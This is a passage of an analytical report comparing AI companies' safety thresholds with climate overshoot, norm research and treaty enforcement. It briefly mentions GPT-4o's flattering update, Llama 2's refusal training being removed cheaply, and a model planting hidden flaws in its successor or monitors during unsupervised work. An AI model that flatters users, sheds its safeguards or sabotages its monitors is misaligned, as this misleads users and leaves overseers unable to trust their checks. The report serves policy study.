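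The result on timing is mixed. Anthropic rewrote the policy before reaching the levels it thought it could not handle, and said so. But it deleted the research threshold it was having trouble ruling out, and nine months later it announced that it had met the next threshold. The chief executive and the officer in charge of the policy propose changes, and the board approves them after consulting the Trust. The decision therefore involved more than one person, but nobody outside the company's own structure could veto it.

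It does better on visibility. Anthropic publishes every old version of the policy and a log of changes, though the log has been late at least once. In October 2024 the company dropped its promise to define tests for the next safety level, and it only recorded this the following March. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* preserves the original text of finished or altered goals, and its *Risk Report* (2026) has a section on recent changes to the thresholds. An important gap is that the current policy does not require the company to say whether a model would have crossed the thresholds it deleted, and outsiders lack the data to work this out. On balance version 3 was a retreat, but Anthropic was unusually open about it.

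OpenAI's removal of persuasion from its framework is harder to judge. The company gave a principled reason for limiting the framework to sudden or irreversible harms, and that reason does not depend on how burdensome compliance is. However, Google DeepMind has since done the opposite, adding harmful manipulation to its own framework, as the Future of Life Institute notes. OpenAI removed the category before any model had been rated High for persuasion, but several were rated one step below, and the company had held back a product over this risk two months earlier.

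OpenAI approved the change itself and stopped rating new models for persuasion in its safety documents. It does publish regular reports on influence campaigns it has disrupted, but these show how some people misuse its models, not how persuasive the models have become. OpenAI could have dropped the release threshold but continued the tests, which would have taken little effort and let outsiders check its reasoning.

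## Going over a limit and coming back

Governments that exceed a limit can keep the limit and try to get back below it. In climate policy, this means letting warming pass 1.5°C, stopping the rise, and then cooling the planet by taking carbon dioxide out of the air. UNEP now regards this as the only remaining way to meet the 1.5°C goal. AI companies have no agreed equivalent. A company that runs a dangerous model without the required safeguards can undo some of the consequences, but others are permanent.

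### How overshoot entered climate policy

The IPCC counts a path as an overshoot only if warming comes back below the limit within a set period, usually by 2100. A path that peaks at 1.8°C and settles just below 1.7°C has overshot 1.7°C but permanently exceeded 1.5°C.

Reisinger, Fuglestvedt and colleagues (2025), in *Overshoot*, trace how the idea of overshoot moved from science into policy. Before the Paris Agreement, the IPCC applied the term mainly to greenhouse gas concentrations. After governments adopted the 1.5°C goal, scientists found that very few scenarios stayed below it, even if global emissions began to fall in 2020. In a 2018 special report, the IPCC therefore described its most ambitious scenarios as limiting warming to 1.5°C "with no or limited overshoot", although most of them exceed that level for several decades. A "limited" overshoot peaks up to about 0.1°C above the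 limit, and a "high" one between 0.1°C and 0.3°C above it. Reisinger and colleagues think the IPCC's wording made it normal to say that the world can limit warming to a given level even if it exceeds that level for a while.

Governments took longer to use the word "overshoot". The Paris Agreement neither mentions overshoot nor rules it out, so governments could describe their policies as consistent with 1.5°C even as that limit was becoming unattainable. According to the trade publication OGN, the first summit text to acknowledge a likely overshoot came from COP30, the UN climate conference in Brazil in November 2025. Governments resolved to "limit both the magnitude and duration of any temperature overshoot", as quoted in RELX's *COP30’s Global ‘Collective Effort’*, but did not say how large or long an overshoot could be.

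Eos' *The World Will Overshoot 1.5°C and Must Now Remove Carbon* reports that in September 2026 UNEP recommended a path of "overshoot, peak and decline", which it called "by no means an acceptable or preferred pathway" but the best one left. In its October report, reposted by Desdemona Despair, UNEP described the lowest overshoot it still considers possible. That scenario has a 66% chance of keeping peak warming to 1.7–1.8°C and about a 50% chance of returning to 1.5°C by 2100. UNEP no longer considers a "limited" overshoot possible, so its best case falls in the IPCC's "high" category.

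At COP31 in Turkey the following month, governments considered repeating the Brazilian promise. A draft, UNFCCC's *Presidency-led Party-driven cover decision* (2026), again referred to the magnitude and duration of overshoot without giving a figure for either, and would have scheduled a high-level discussion of it for the next summit. Governments did not adopt the final version. Carbon Brief's *COP31* (2026) reports that the EU, the UK and several climate-vulnerable countries rejected the text, which lacked clear references to curbing fossil fuels. Chatterjee and Kung (2026), in *'Antalya pact' at COP 31 collapses as EU brinkmanship derails decision*, blame the EU for insisting on those references when many developing countries were willing to accept the text. Neither account suggests that the wording on overshoot caused the collapse.

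### How much carbon a return requires

Warming rises roughly in proportion to all the carbon dioxide that people have ever emitted. The IPCC's best estimate is 0.45°C for every 1,000 billion tonnes. When emissions reach net zero, meaning that people remove as much carbon dioxide as they emit, warming roughly stops but does not reverse. To bring it down by 0.1°C, people would have to remove more than they emit until the difference adds up to:

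1,000 billion tonnes × 0.1 ÷ 0.45 ≈ 220 billion tonnes

Reisinger and colleagues give a wide range of 160 to 370 billion tonnes. Their central figure equals a little over five years of carbon dioxide emissions at the present rate of about 40 billion tonnes a year. In the other direction, UNEP estimates that every five years of emissions at current levels raises peak warming by about 0.1°C. A government that delays cuts for five years and plans to make up for it later is therefore relying on someone to remove almost all of that carbon from the air.

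If countries reached net zero in 2050 and spread the removal of 220 billion tonnes over the following 50 years, they would need to remove 4.4 billion tonnes a year, plus enough to cancel their remaining emissions from aircraft, farms and factories. Current removal methods other than planting trees capture about 2 million tonnes a year in total, according to Schleussner, Ganti and colleagues (2024), in *Overconfidence in climate overshoot*. That is less than a two-thousandth of the amount required. Trees can remove some of the carbon, but they take up land that people also need for food, and a fire can release the carbon again.

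UNEP's best scenario involves removing about 320 billion tonnes this century. By the formula above, that would lower warming by only 0.14°C, which seems too little to get from 1.7–1.8°C back to 1.5°C. This is probably because UNEP uses different odds for the two temperatures. Warming has a 66% chance of staying below the peak figure, so the central estimate of the peak is lower, while the return to 1.5°C is only as likely as not. Cuts in methane, which leaves the air within decades, can also provide some cooling. A government that wanted 66% confidence in the return would have to plan for more removal than UNEP's figure.

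### Why the return is uncertain

Schleussner and colleagues tested how misleading central estimates can be. They took a scenario in which emissions reach net zero around mid-century and warming peaks close to 1.5°C, so no extra carbon removal is needed on the central estimate. They ran it through 2,237 versions of a simple climate model, each with a different but physically plausible response to emissions. In a quarter of the runs, getting back to 1.5°C by 2100 took at least 400 billion tonnes of net removal, about ten years of present emissions.

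The IPCC's categories have the same weakness. In a scenario with a "high" overshoot of up to 0.3°C, the 1.8°C peak is a median rather than a cap, and warming could go considerably higher. Schleussner and colleagues conclude that nobody can be confident of bringing temperatures down on the timescales that people now expect. They recommend cutting emissions as fast as possible and building the capacity to remove several hundred billion tonnes of carbon dioxide as insurance. That capacity would not be available as insurance if countries had already committed it to offsetting emissions they could have avoided.

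Simple climate models are least reliable at predicting how the planet cools when people remove more carbon than they emit, because scientists have never observed this happening. Some studies find that the planet cools as readily as it warmed, and others find a small difference. But the main result depends mostly on how strongly the climate responds while it is still warming, which scientists understand better.

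### What would not come back

Bringing global warming back down to 1.5°C would reverse only some of the effects of exceeding it. Changes in heat extremes and average rainfall should largely reverse as the global temperature falls, though some regions may differ. Arctic sea ice would recover after a delay of years to decades. Forests and marine food webs could take centuries to recover, some would settle into a different state, and extinct species would not return.

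Sea level would keep rising, because the deep ocean and the ice sheets respond to warming over centuries. Schleussner and colleagues estimate that each 100 years spent above 1.5°C adds about 40 cm to sea level by 2300, on top of roughly 80 cm without any overshoot. If the world crosses 1.5°C around 2030 and returns in 2100, that implies about 28 cm of extra rise, though it could be up to three times as much. Coming back is still worthwhile, because a slow decline in temperature would avoid about 40 cm of rise by 2300 compared with staying at the peak.

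Reisinger and colleagues also distinguish hazards from risks. A heatwave is a hazard, and the risk also depends on how many people are exposed, how vulnerable they are, and the side effects of the response to climate change. If a drought during the overshoot leaves families poor and children malnourished, the risk to them can stay high after the rains return. But if cities use the decades of overshoot to redesign buildings and protect old people from heat, fewer people might die in heatwaves afterwards than if the world had never exceeded 1.5°C. They offer these as illustrations, since hardly anyone has studied actual risks after an overshoot.

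Returning from 1.7°C to 1.5°C may not always be better than staying at 1.7°C, because removing carbon dioxide has its own risks. Large plantations could damage ecosystems already weakened by warming, and governments might spend less on adaptation because they expect temperatures to fall.

### Whether a planned return excuses delay

In 2017, the German researchers Geden and Löschel argued in *Define limits for temperature overshoot targets* that letting temperatures overshoot a limit, without fixing by how much or for how long, would turn a strict limit into a benchmark that governments could exceed for as long as they liked. Nobody could then hold politicians accountable, because they could not fail. Geden and Löschel also predicted that diplomats, rather than openly asking for a weaker goal, would ask scientists under what circumstances the goal was still achievable, and that the scientists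 would oblige by changing their assumptions.

Geden and Löschel wanted climate scientists to fix several standards in advance. Any overshoot would have to end by 2100 or be called a failure. Scientists would limit the size and length of an overshoot based on the damage it would cause, and would allow no overshoot of 2°C. Scenarios would need at least a 66% chance of success and would state how much carbon people must remove.

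UNEP's new scenarios follow some of this advice. They keep the 2100 date, state the amount of removal, and include a separate path with a 66% chance of peaking at 1.9°C. But the return to 1.5°C has only an even chance, and the governments' texts set no maximum. The prediction about changing assumptions has also held up fairly well. UNEP had to assume that deep cuts would start later to find a path that still reached the goal, although it did so openly.

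It is harder to show that the prospect of a return has caused governments to delay. Emissions rose for decades before anyone discussed overshoot, and governments have other reasons to postpone cuts. A 2017 experiment by Victoria Campbell-Arvai and colleagues offers some evidence about the public. Americans who read about carbon removal saw climate change as less threatening, which slightly reduced their support for cutting emissions. The worry persists, and Climate Analytics complained that UNEP's September study of overshoot barely mentioned phasing out fossil fuels.

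Without a maximum and an end date, nobody can tell whether a government that has gone over a limit is coming back or has given up. This is a reason to have fixed limits even without proof that overshoot plans cause delay.

### What coming back could mean for AI

An AI company that has breached a threshold can return to compliance without making its model less capable. If the model lacks required security controls, the breach ends when they are in place. The equivalent of an overshoot is therefore a period in which a company has or offers a model above a capability threshold without the required safeguards. The size of the overshoot depends on how much protection is missing and how many people can use the model, and it lasts until the safeguards work.

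Whether the company gets back to where it would have been depends on what happened in the meantime. The easiest step to reverse is giving people access to a model that runs on the company's own computers. In April 2025, OpenAI released an update that made its GPT-4o model flatter users and endorse their bad ideas. It began withdrawing the update three days later and finished in about a day. No user had a copy of the model, so OpenAI could replace it for everyone. Users did keep what the model had written for them, which matters little for a flattering chatbot, but a working cyberattack would remain just as useful after the user lost access to the model.

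Retiring a hosted model goes further, but a company can easily reverse that too. OpenAI removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT in August 2025, then restored it for paying users within days because many complained. Companies usually keep the weights of retired models, and Anthropic promised in November 2025 to preserve those of its publicly released models for as long as the company exists. But a company that retires a model because it is dangerous still has to protect the stored weights from theft.

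Pausing training, as OpenAI did while preparing Astra, is like reaching net-zero emissions, because it stops the increase but does not reduce what already exists. The closest equivalent to removing carbon would be deleting the weights, which Anthropic's earlier policy allowed as a last resort. Deletion works only if nobody else has a copy. Even then, the company's researchers still know how they built the model and could probably build another at lower cost a year or two later.

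### When a company loses control

A company cannot recall a model once outsiders have its weights. Meta gave its LLaMA model to approved researchers in February 2023, and about a week later someone posted the weights on a public forum. Meta asked websites to take copies down, but the copies kept spreading, and hobbyists were soon running the model on laptops. LLaMA was too weak to do much damage, but a leak of a model like Astra would be much more serious and just as permanent.

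A deliberate open release has the same effect, and users may be able to remove the developer's safeguards. In 2023, Pranav Gade and colleagues took a version of Llama 2 that Meta had trained to refuse harmful requests and undid most of that training for less than $200. If a company discovers after an open release that its model was above a threshold, it can publish a warning or release a safer version, but it can't make anyone switch. The company would be in the same position if its model copied itself to computers outside the company's control.

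Methods spread even without a leak. In September 2024, OpenAI introduced o1, a model that reasons at length before it answers, and hid most of that reasoning from users. Four months later the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, a model with similar abilities, along with its weights and a description of how it had trained them. OpenAI said it had seen signs that DeepSeek had used the outputs of OpenAI's models. DeepSeek also developed its own methods, and may have needed only to know that the approach worked. After R1's release, withdrawing o1 would not have stopped people from using a model with similar abilities.

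The harm itself is usually the hardest consequence to reverse. In September 2025, Anthropic found that a group it believed was sponsored by the Chinese state was using Claude to attack about 30 organisations. Over the next ten days, Anthropic banned the accounts and warned the victims. But the attackers had already broken into a few of the targets, and banning them could not recover the information they had copied. A company can restore files from a backup or compensate people for lost money, but nobody can reverse deaths from a biological attack.

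Breaching a security threshold and then returning to it differs from overshooting a climate target because the harm can come all at once. Warming gets worse gradually, and each year above 1.5°C adds roughly as much damage as the years around it. A company with poor security may go months without harm and then have its model weights stolen in one night. Suppose that thieves have a 2% chance each month of stealing a badly protected model. The chance that they have stolen it is 2% after one month and about 11% after six (1 − 0.98⁶). A shorter breach makes theft less likely, but the loss is equally permanent however long the breach lasts.

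### Lowering the risk while the ability remains

Reisinger and colleagues distinguish between hazard and risk. A model's ability to attack software is the hazard, and the risk also depends on how much vulnerable software there is. When a software maker repairs a flaw, every model that could have exploited it becomes a little less dangerous, including stolen and openly released ones that no company can recall. Defences are therefore the main way to reduce the risk from an ability that has already spread.

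A software repair can protect computers from a leaked hacking tool, but only if it is installed. In 2017, a group called the Shadow Brokers published EternalBlue, a tool stolen from the US National Security Agency. The agency could not take it back. Microsoft had released a repair for the underlying flaw a month earlier, but many organisations had not installed it. In May, criminals or spies used EternalBlue to spread the WannaCry virus to more than 200,000 computers, some of them in British hospitals.

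Helen Toner, a former member of OpenAI's board, argued in 2025 that society should use the "adaptation buffer", the time between a leading company's first dangerous model and the spread of similar models, to strengthen its defences. Anthropic put a similar idea into practice in 2026 when it held back its Mythos model and let selected organisations use it to find and repair flaws in their own software. The gap between o1 and R1 suggests that such a buffer may last only a few months. A large software company can repair a serious flaw in that time, but a hospital or a water company may not be able to replace old equipment that no longer receives repairs.

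Biology offers less room for this. Companies that sell synthetic DNA can screen their orders, and governments can stockpile masks and medicines, but people can't install a repair against a new virus. Vaccines take months to develop at best, and then health services have to give them to billions of people. Better defences can justify relaxing a safeguard once they work. A plan to build them later deserves the same scepticism as a plan to remove carbon later.

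### Which thresholds can tolerate a temporary breach

A short breach is tolerable if the company controls every copy of the model, can withdraw access quickly, and would notice any harm while it was still small. Late documentation usually meets these conditions. So does a delay in improving filters on a model that only a few trusted testers can use, as long as the model can't help with mass-casualty weapons. Breaching a limit on persuasion is more doubtful, because withdrawing a model after an election would not change the result.

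Even in these cases, the company should set the end date and the maximum number of users before the breach begins, and plan for the safeguards to take longer than its central estimate. Otherwise it would have the same freedom that Geden and Löschel worried about giving governments.

Security for the weights of a highly capable model should have no grace period, because theft can't be undone and may go unnoticed. There should also be no grace period for open release above a dangerous threshold, or for public access to a model that could substantially help someone make a biological weapon. If the safeguards are not ready, the company has to keep the model away from outsiders or stop running it until the safeguards are in place.

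A temporary breach of a threshold for AI that speeds up AI research can also have lasting effects, even though the model may never leave the company. In a few weeks of unsupervised work, the model could develop better training methods, which the company would keep after it restored supervision and rivals might soon copy. The model could also plant hidden flaws in its successor or in the systems that monitor it, and staff might not find them. The company would then rely on compromised tools to judge whether it had returned to compliance.

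## Whether a broken limit loses its credibility

Even after a company ends a breach, fewer people may believe its next promise. Other companies and governments may then keep their own promises less carefully, because they expect everyone else to break theirs. But these effects don't always follow. Governments still affirm the 1.5°C limit as they exceed it, and Anthropic raised a record sum from investors nine months after it dropped its promise to pause.

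### A model of promise-keeping

Suppose that a government or company keeps a costly promise only if it expects to lose more by breaking it:

C < p(S + R)

Here C is what the promiser gives up by keeping the promise, p is the chance that others detect a breach, S is the penalty, and R is the value of being trusted later.

Suppose an AI developer has promised to pause if its safeguards are not ready, and it would lose 100 by pausing. If it broke the promise, others would have an 80% chance of detecting the breach. The developer would then face a penalty of only 1, because the promise is voluntary, but it would also lose future trust worth 150. Its expected loss from breaking the promise is 0.8 × (1 + 150) = 120.8, which is more than 100, so it pauses.

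Suppose the developer breaks a promise once, perhaps in a year when a pause is unusually expensive. People trust it less, so it has less trust left to lose, and R falls by half to 75. The next time, it expects to lose only 0.8 × (1 + 75) = 60.8 by breaking its promise, so it won't pause even if the cost of a pause has returned to 100. To make the developer pause, a regulator would have to raise the penalty from 1 to more than 50.

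A developer whose reputation is intact can also break its promise. If the chance of detection falls from 80% to 60%, the expected loss from breaking it falls to 90.6, less than the loss from pausing. AI companies do most of their own testing, so outsiders may well miss a breach. A company can also stand to lose more by pausing, for example when several rivals are close behind. Outsiders who see only the broken promise can't tell whether the company cares less about trust or has more to lose from a pause.

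The model's biggest simplification is to treat trust as a single number. Suppose 50 of the 150 comes from safety researchers and concerned staff, and only this group's trust falls, by half. R then falls to 125 and the expected loss to 100.8, which is just enough for the company to keep its next promise. Some investors may even prefer a company that breaks its promise to pause.

Political scientists have long argued about whether governments judge each other by past conduct. *Redefining the Debate Over Reputation and Credibility in International Security* (2020), a review of recent books, describes progress towards agreement that reputation matters, though more under some conditions than others.

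### Experiments with shared thresholds

In 2008 Manfred Milinski and colleagues tested whether groups would pay to avoid a dangerous threshold. They divided volunteers into groups of six and gave each person €40. According to *Resource heterogeneity leads to unjust effort distribution in climate change mitigation*, players could put €0, €2 or €4 into a common fund in each of ten rounds, and a group needed €120 to succeed. The researchers spent the fund on a newspaper advertisement about the climate. If a group succeeded, its members kept whatever they had not paid in. If it failed, they faced a known risk of losing the money they had kept.

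An equal share of the target was €20 per person. The table compares paying that share in a successful group with paying nothing in a group that fails.

| Risk of losing everything after failure | Kept after paying an equal share | Average kept after paying nothing | Groups that succeeded |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | €20 | €4 | 5 of 10 |
| 50% | €20 | €20 | 1 of 10 |
| 10% | €20 | €36 | 0 of 10 |

The last row is unsurprising, because players did better by keeping their money. The first row is more worrying, because half the groups failed even though players had a strong reason to reach the target and knew exactly where it was. According to *Evolutionary Dynamics of Strategic Behavior in a Collective-Risk Dilemma*, most groups in the experiment missed by a small margin, which is the worst way to fail because the players paid most of the cost and got no protection.

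Real thresholds are also harder to locate. Barrett and Dannenberg (2012) found in *Climate negotiations under scientific uncertainty* that groups usually cooperated to avoid crossing a known threshold, even when they were unsure how much damage would follow. Cooperation collapsed when they were unsure where the threshold was.

Players have less reason to pay for protection when they are unsure where the threshold lies. Suppose that crossing it costs each player €15 and that each unit of protection costs €1. If the group needs 150 units and has 149, a player who buys the last one saves €15. But if the threshold could be anywhere between 100 and 200 units, one more unit reduces the chance of disaster by only one percentage point, which is worth 15 cents to the player who buys it. With a range of 145 to 155, the same unit is worth €1.50, so it is worth buying. In 2014 Barrett and Dannenberg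 varied the range and found a dividing line of this kind. Groups often avoided disaster when the uncertainty was small, and almost never did when it was large.

Governments set a precise limit on global warming, but it is still uncertain where the worst damage begins. AI companies have the same problem, because nobody knows how capable a model must be before a catastrophe becomes likely. An agreed threshold can restore the incentive to stay below it only if crossing it is certain to bring a consequence, such as a penalty.

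These experiments can't show what happens to cooperation after a failure, because the game ends at the threshold. Governments that fail to keep warming below 1.5°C will still have to decide how much to emit the next year. *When Fairness Is Not Enough*, a later study with the same kind of game, leaves this out when it compares its target to 1.5°C on the grounds that the world either stays below it or fails.

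Some experiments come closer. In *Extortionate strategies dominate the climate change game* (Milinski, 2015), groups of 18 people played three games in a row, so a group that missed its target kept playing. But each game was independent, and damage from one did not carry over to the next. In *Communicating sentiment and outlook reverses inaction against collective risks*, players could tell each other how they felt and what they expected. Those already inclined to cooperate then coped better with a growing shortfall, while free riders took no notice. This is evidence about groups that are falling behind but have not yet failed.

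In the most relevant experiment, published in 2006, Maurice Schweitzer and colleagues had participants repeatedly decide how much money to entrust to a partner, who at first kept it all. When the partner then behaved reliably for several rounds, trust recovered. But if the partner had also lied about what they would do, trust never fully recovered, even after an apology and a new promise. The stakes were a few dollars and the relationship lasted minutes, so the result may not carry over to companies. It does suggest that trust can recover after a breach, and that deception does more lasting damage than the breach itself.

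### Why some broken norms survive

States fairly often break international norms, which are shared expectations about how states should behave, and some norms survive. Deitelhoff and Zimmermann (2013), in *Things We Lost in the Fire*, argue that a norm's survival depends on what states dispute. Arguing about whether a norm covers a particular case, or what it requires there, usually makes it more precise, while arguing that it should not bind anyone weakens it. On this account, a norm is stable as long as states mostly comply and still describe violations as violations.

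One of Deitelhoff and Zimmermann's two cases is the "responsibility to protect", which governments adopted at the UN in 2005. Each state must protect its people from genocide, war crimes, ethnic cleansing and crimes against humanity, and other states should step in if it fails. Governments have since disagreed about when to apply the norm. After a cyclone hit Myanmar in 2008 and its military rulers refused foreign help, France's foreign minister tried to invoke it. Other governments objected, and it became clear that the norm does not generally cover natural disasters. The Security Council authorised force in Libya in 2011 but could not agree on Syria. Although the norm did little for the people of Syria, hardly any government denied the responsibility itself, so Deitelhoff and Zimmermann conclude that the norm was still valid.

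The other case is commercial whaling. The International Whaling Commission agreed to suspend it in 1982, and by the end of the decade it had stopped. At first, disputes were about exceptions, such as whaling for scientific research. In the 1990s, whaling countries increasingly rejected the ban itself. Its supporters had justified it as a temporary measure while scientists were unsure how many whales remained, and some species turned out not to be endangered. Norway resumed commercial whaling in 1993 and Iceland in 2006. Their catch stayed small, at 516 minke whales in 2012, but criticism from other countries declined. In 2019 Japan, which had been hunting under the scientific exception, left the commission and resumed commercial whaling in its own waters.

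AI thresholds may have the same weakness as the whaling ban. Companies often justify safeguards by saying they are uncertain what a model can do. If that uncertainty shrinks and the model looks harmless, people who still want the safeguards need another reason, and others may suspect that the first reason was a pretext.

*International Norm Disputes* (Zimmermann, Deitelhoff and colleagues, 2023) tested the theory on six cases, including the ban on torture and the end of the transatlantic slave trade. It confirmed the main pattern but found that disputes about how to apply a norm stay harmless only if they don't become permanent. In the modern cases, states began to reject norms outright when they thought international institutions were treating them unfairly, while in the historical cases the challengers' power mattered more.

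The theory has some weaknesses. It defines a strong norm partly by whether violations are called violations, so a dispute about a norm's validity weakens it almost by definition. Whale catches are a more independent test, and they did not surge. *Indeterminacy, Uncertain Contexts and the Dual Nature of Norms*, a post on the international relations blog Duck of Minerva, also argues that rejecting a norm can help to stabilise it. A government that explains why it refuses to comply confirms that the norm exists and states what it means.

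### Testing the theory on 1.5°C

The 1.5°C limit has survived its failure well, judging by how most arguments about it concern its application and not whether it should exist. Governments and scientists disagree about how many years to average, how large an overshoot is acceptable, and which countries must cut emissions first. The United States has left the Paris Agreement, and critics such as Bill Gates would prefer another measure of success, but few governments call the limit a mistake. In July 2025 the International Court of Justice described 1.5°C as the parties' agreed primary temperature goal.

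Compliance with the limit is poor, and Deitelhoff and Zimmermann also regard compliance as necessary in the long run. Endorsing the limit may commit a government to little, because no country has an assigned share of it. In the terms of the model, everyone can see the collective failure, but p is close to zero for each government. The EU, the UK and several vulnerable countries refused to accept a weak text at COP31. This is better evidence than endorsement that the goal still matters to them, because they gave up an agreement over it.

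Something similar happened with an older climate limit. In 2008 the writer Bill McKibben and others founded the campaign group 350.org, named after 350 parts per million, a safe concentration of carbon dioxide. The atmosphere had passed that level about twenty years earlier and is now above 420. The number helped build a worldwide movement after it was crossed, but it did not keep emissions down.

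### The statement against Anthropic

McKibben also signed *The MisAnthropic Statement*, the most prominent public attack on an AI company's credibility. The Center for AI Safety (CAIS), a San Francisco nonprofit, organised the statement and released it on 18 November 2026, the day before Anthropic's shares began trading. The signatories accuse Anthropic of warning about AI that improves itself while racing to build it first. They write that the company "has quietly weakened its safety pledges" and is "not a safe AI company".

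Constantin (2026) reports in *‘Not a safe AI company’* that the organisers cited the promise to pause that Anthropic dropped in February. They also said Anthropic was presenting self-improving AI to investors as a core advantage and had lobbied to weaken AI safety bills. Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026) report in *AISN #86*, the organisers' newsletter, that the statement had more than 1,000 signatures within a week.

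The Center for AI Safety's *Anthropic is Not a Safe AI Company* (2026) fairly calls the signatories a "rare coalition". They include the Nobel laureates Oliver Hart and Sheldon Glashow, the leaders of several groups that want AI development to pause, and Guillaume Verdon, who founded a movement to speed it up and presumably did not want Anthropic to pause. The signatories therefore agree that Anthropic's conduct does not match its reputation, but they do not all agree that AI companies should stop at a threshold. Their statement is better evidence of lost trust in one company than of support for the limit Anthropic abandoned.

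"Quietly" is also hard to defend as a description of the February rewrite, because Anthropic announced it in a post and gave its reasons. It describes the company's October 2024 revision better, because Anthropic dropped promises in that revision and took five months to record one of the removals.

Some of the distrust of Anthropic predates its policy change. *What could be more topical on the EAF*, a summary of an earlier post on the Effective Altruism Forum, describes complaints that investors had too much influence over the company and that its severance agreements had contained hidden clauses against criticising it. We can't tell from the statement how much trust Anthropic lost by changing its policy, since some signatories may have distrusted it already.

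Anthropic's reply to its critics was general. *Inside Anthropic's culture clash* (Nolan, 2026) quotes a spokesperson who said the company had tried to create "a race to the top on safety" and told Nolan, "We remain true to our vision". The quoted reply does not mention the promise to pause. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, told Nolan that Anthropic was "absolutely not the voice of the AI safety community".

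### Who treated Anthropic differently

Investors did not seem to mind. Anthropic's share sale raised more than $81 billion, the most in history, and initially valued the company at $1.5 trillion. That rose to about $1.76 trillion by the end of the first day. It had fallen closer to $1 trillion by 28 November, but Nolan does not link the fall to the statement or the policy change. The prospectus had warned of "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity", so buyers knew that Anthropic considered its technology dangerous. A promise to pause would have threatened their returns, and some may have valued the company more highly without it.

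Staff showed more sign of a reaction, though it is hard to connect to the rewrite. Jacob Coxon, a researcher, resigned on 9 September over concern that AI could cause human extinction, according to *AISN #81* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026). On the day of the share sale, Coxon joined more than 100 protesters outside Anthropic's headquarters to demand a ban on using AI to build more powerful AI autonomously. Former employees and others familiar with the company told Nolan that it had at times struggled to keep its safety culture as it grew. It still grew to more than 5,000 employees, so any loss of trust had not stopped it from hiring.

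The effect on rivals matters most for thresholds in general. In March 2026 the Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter #69* described a "vicious cycle" in which looser commitments speed up AI development, and faster development gives companies a reason to loosen them further. The timing only partly supports this. OpenAI and Google DeepMind had made some safeguards depend on competitors in 2025, before Anthropic's rewrite, so Anthropic may have been following as much as leading. OpenAI also accepted a costly slowdown over Astra in August, six months after the rewrite.

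Bans on military work are a clearer example of companies dropping promises one after another. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) records that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta all once banned military uses of their models and gradually reversed course between 2024 and 2026. OpenAI removed its general ban in January 2024, and Google dropped its pledge not to build AI for weapons in February 2025. Each reversal probably made the next less embarrassing. But all four companies faced the same political pressure and wanted the same government contracts, so each might have reversed course even if the others had not.

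The Future of Life Institute gave Anthropic a C+ in its July 2026 index, the same grade it gave in December 2025, before the rewrite. MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *Anthropic tops 2026 AI Safety Index* reports that Anthropic led in five of the six areas in July, while OpenAI led in risk assessment because it had a broader set of tests and more outside testing. The institute grades companies on many things besides their promises, so dropping a commitment can have little effect on the overall grade.

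Some members of Congress also continued to work with the company. In October, Anthropic's head of federal affairs, Anthony Cimino, responded to the leak of an AI bill the company had drafted. He said policymakers had wanted to see Anthropic's ideas as a bill, and that the company had shared the text with a few offices (quoted in Mowshowitz, 2026, *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*). This is a company lobbyist's account, and lawmakers may consult a large company without trusting it. Mowshowitz, who follows AI policy closely, thought circulating such a draft was itself a bad sign.

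On this evidence, Anthropic lost trust mainly among people who already cared about AI safety, and lost little among those who provide its money. The second invented example, in which only part of R falls, fits this better than the first. This pattern is still bad for voluntary thresholds, because a company whose investors are indifferent to a broken promise has less reason to keep the next one.

### Admitting that a promise can't be kept

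Williams and Freund thought it better for Anthropic to drop its promise openly than to keep it and then use the exception. When a company withdraws a promise openly, others learn that keeping it would have meant giving up more than the company had expected. If they discover a hidden breach, they also learn that the company conceals things. Schweitzer's experiment supports the distinction, since deception kept trust from fully recovering.

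But a promise is valuable to others only if its maker will keep it when doing so goes against the maker's interests. If people come to expect a company to withdraw half of its promises before they fall due, a promise that would have been worth 150 to the company in trust is worth about 75, even if the company was honest each time. That is the same loss as after the breach in the first example.

Anthropic had also benefited from its promise before dropping it. For more than two years, it could point to the promise when it recruited researchers and advised governments. Some of those researchers and governments might have acted differently if they had known the company would withdraw it. Admitting a mistake before anyone has relied on the promise does others much less harm.

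The norm research suggests that Anthropic's open withdrawal may be worse for the norm than using its old exception for careless rivals would have been, although it may be better for trust in the company. If Anthropic had used the exception, it would have accepted the duty to pause and argued that the duty did not apply in this case. Instead it argued that a developer that pauses alone may make the world less safe. That argument challenges the duty itself, and other companies can use it too.

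Canada left the Kyoto Protocol in December 2011, and its government said openly that the country's target was out of reach. Canada had promised to cut emissions to 6% below their 1990 level, but they had risen instead. Other countries criticised the withdrawal but kept negotiating with Canada, which later joined the Paris Agreement. By then it had adopted an easier target for 2020, which it also missed. This is only one case, but admitting that the first target was out of reach did not make Canada's next commitment more reliable.

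*Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026) takes a middle position. It credits Anthropic with bold stands that required real sacrifice, but judges its safety culture inadequate. In this view, a company can be the best available option and still not be good enough. Anthropic's decision on 30 November to delay its newest model is the kind of sacrifice that could win back some trust. But the participants in Schweitzer's experiment needed to see several rounds of reliable behaviour, and this was only one delay.

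## Who can enforce a threshold against a lab or a government

A company or government that can withstand a loss of trust may keep a burdensome promise only if someone else can penalize it for breaking that promise. Climate negotiators once agreed on a penalty for countries that exceeded their emissions limits, but left it out of the next treaty. AI law, by contrast, is adding penalties. California and the EU can now fine developers, and California sued OpenAI in November 2026.

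### Kyoto's penalty

The Kyoto Protocol of 1997 gave most developed countries an emissions allowance for 2008 to 2012. A country could buy unused allowance from others or earn credits by paying for cuts abroad. If it was still over its limit when the accounts closed, the treaty's ten-member enforcement branch would deduct 1.3 times the excess from its next allowance. The country would also have to submit a plan for catching up and could not sell allowance in the meantime.

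Suppose a country had an allowance of 500 million tonnes and emitted 550 million. Its allowance for the next period would fall by 50 × 1.3 = 65 million tonnes, say from 480 million to 415 million. The extra 15 million worked like interest and was meant to discourage governments from delaying their cuts.

Canada faced a much larger deduction. Its allowance for the five years was about 2.8 billion tonnes, and it emitted about 3.5 billion. Unless it bought credits, the deduction would have been 0.7 × 1.3 = 0.91 billion tonnes, more than a year of its emissions. Its environment minister, Peter Kent, put the cost of staying in the treaty at C$14 billion. But any party could leave a year after giving notice. Canada gave notice on 15 December 2011, so it left about two weeks before the period ended, and the enforcement branch never calculated a penalty.

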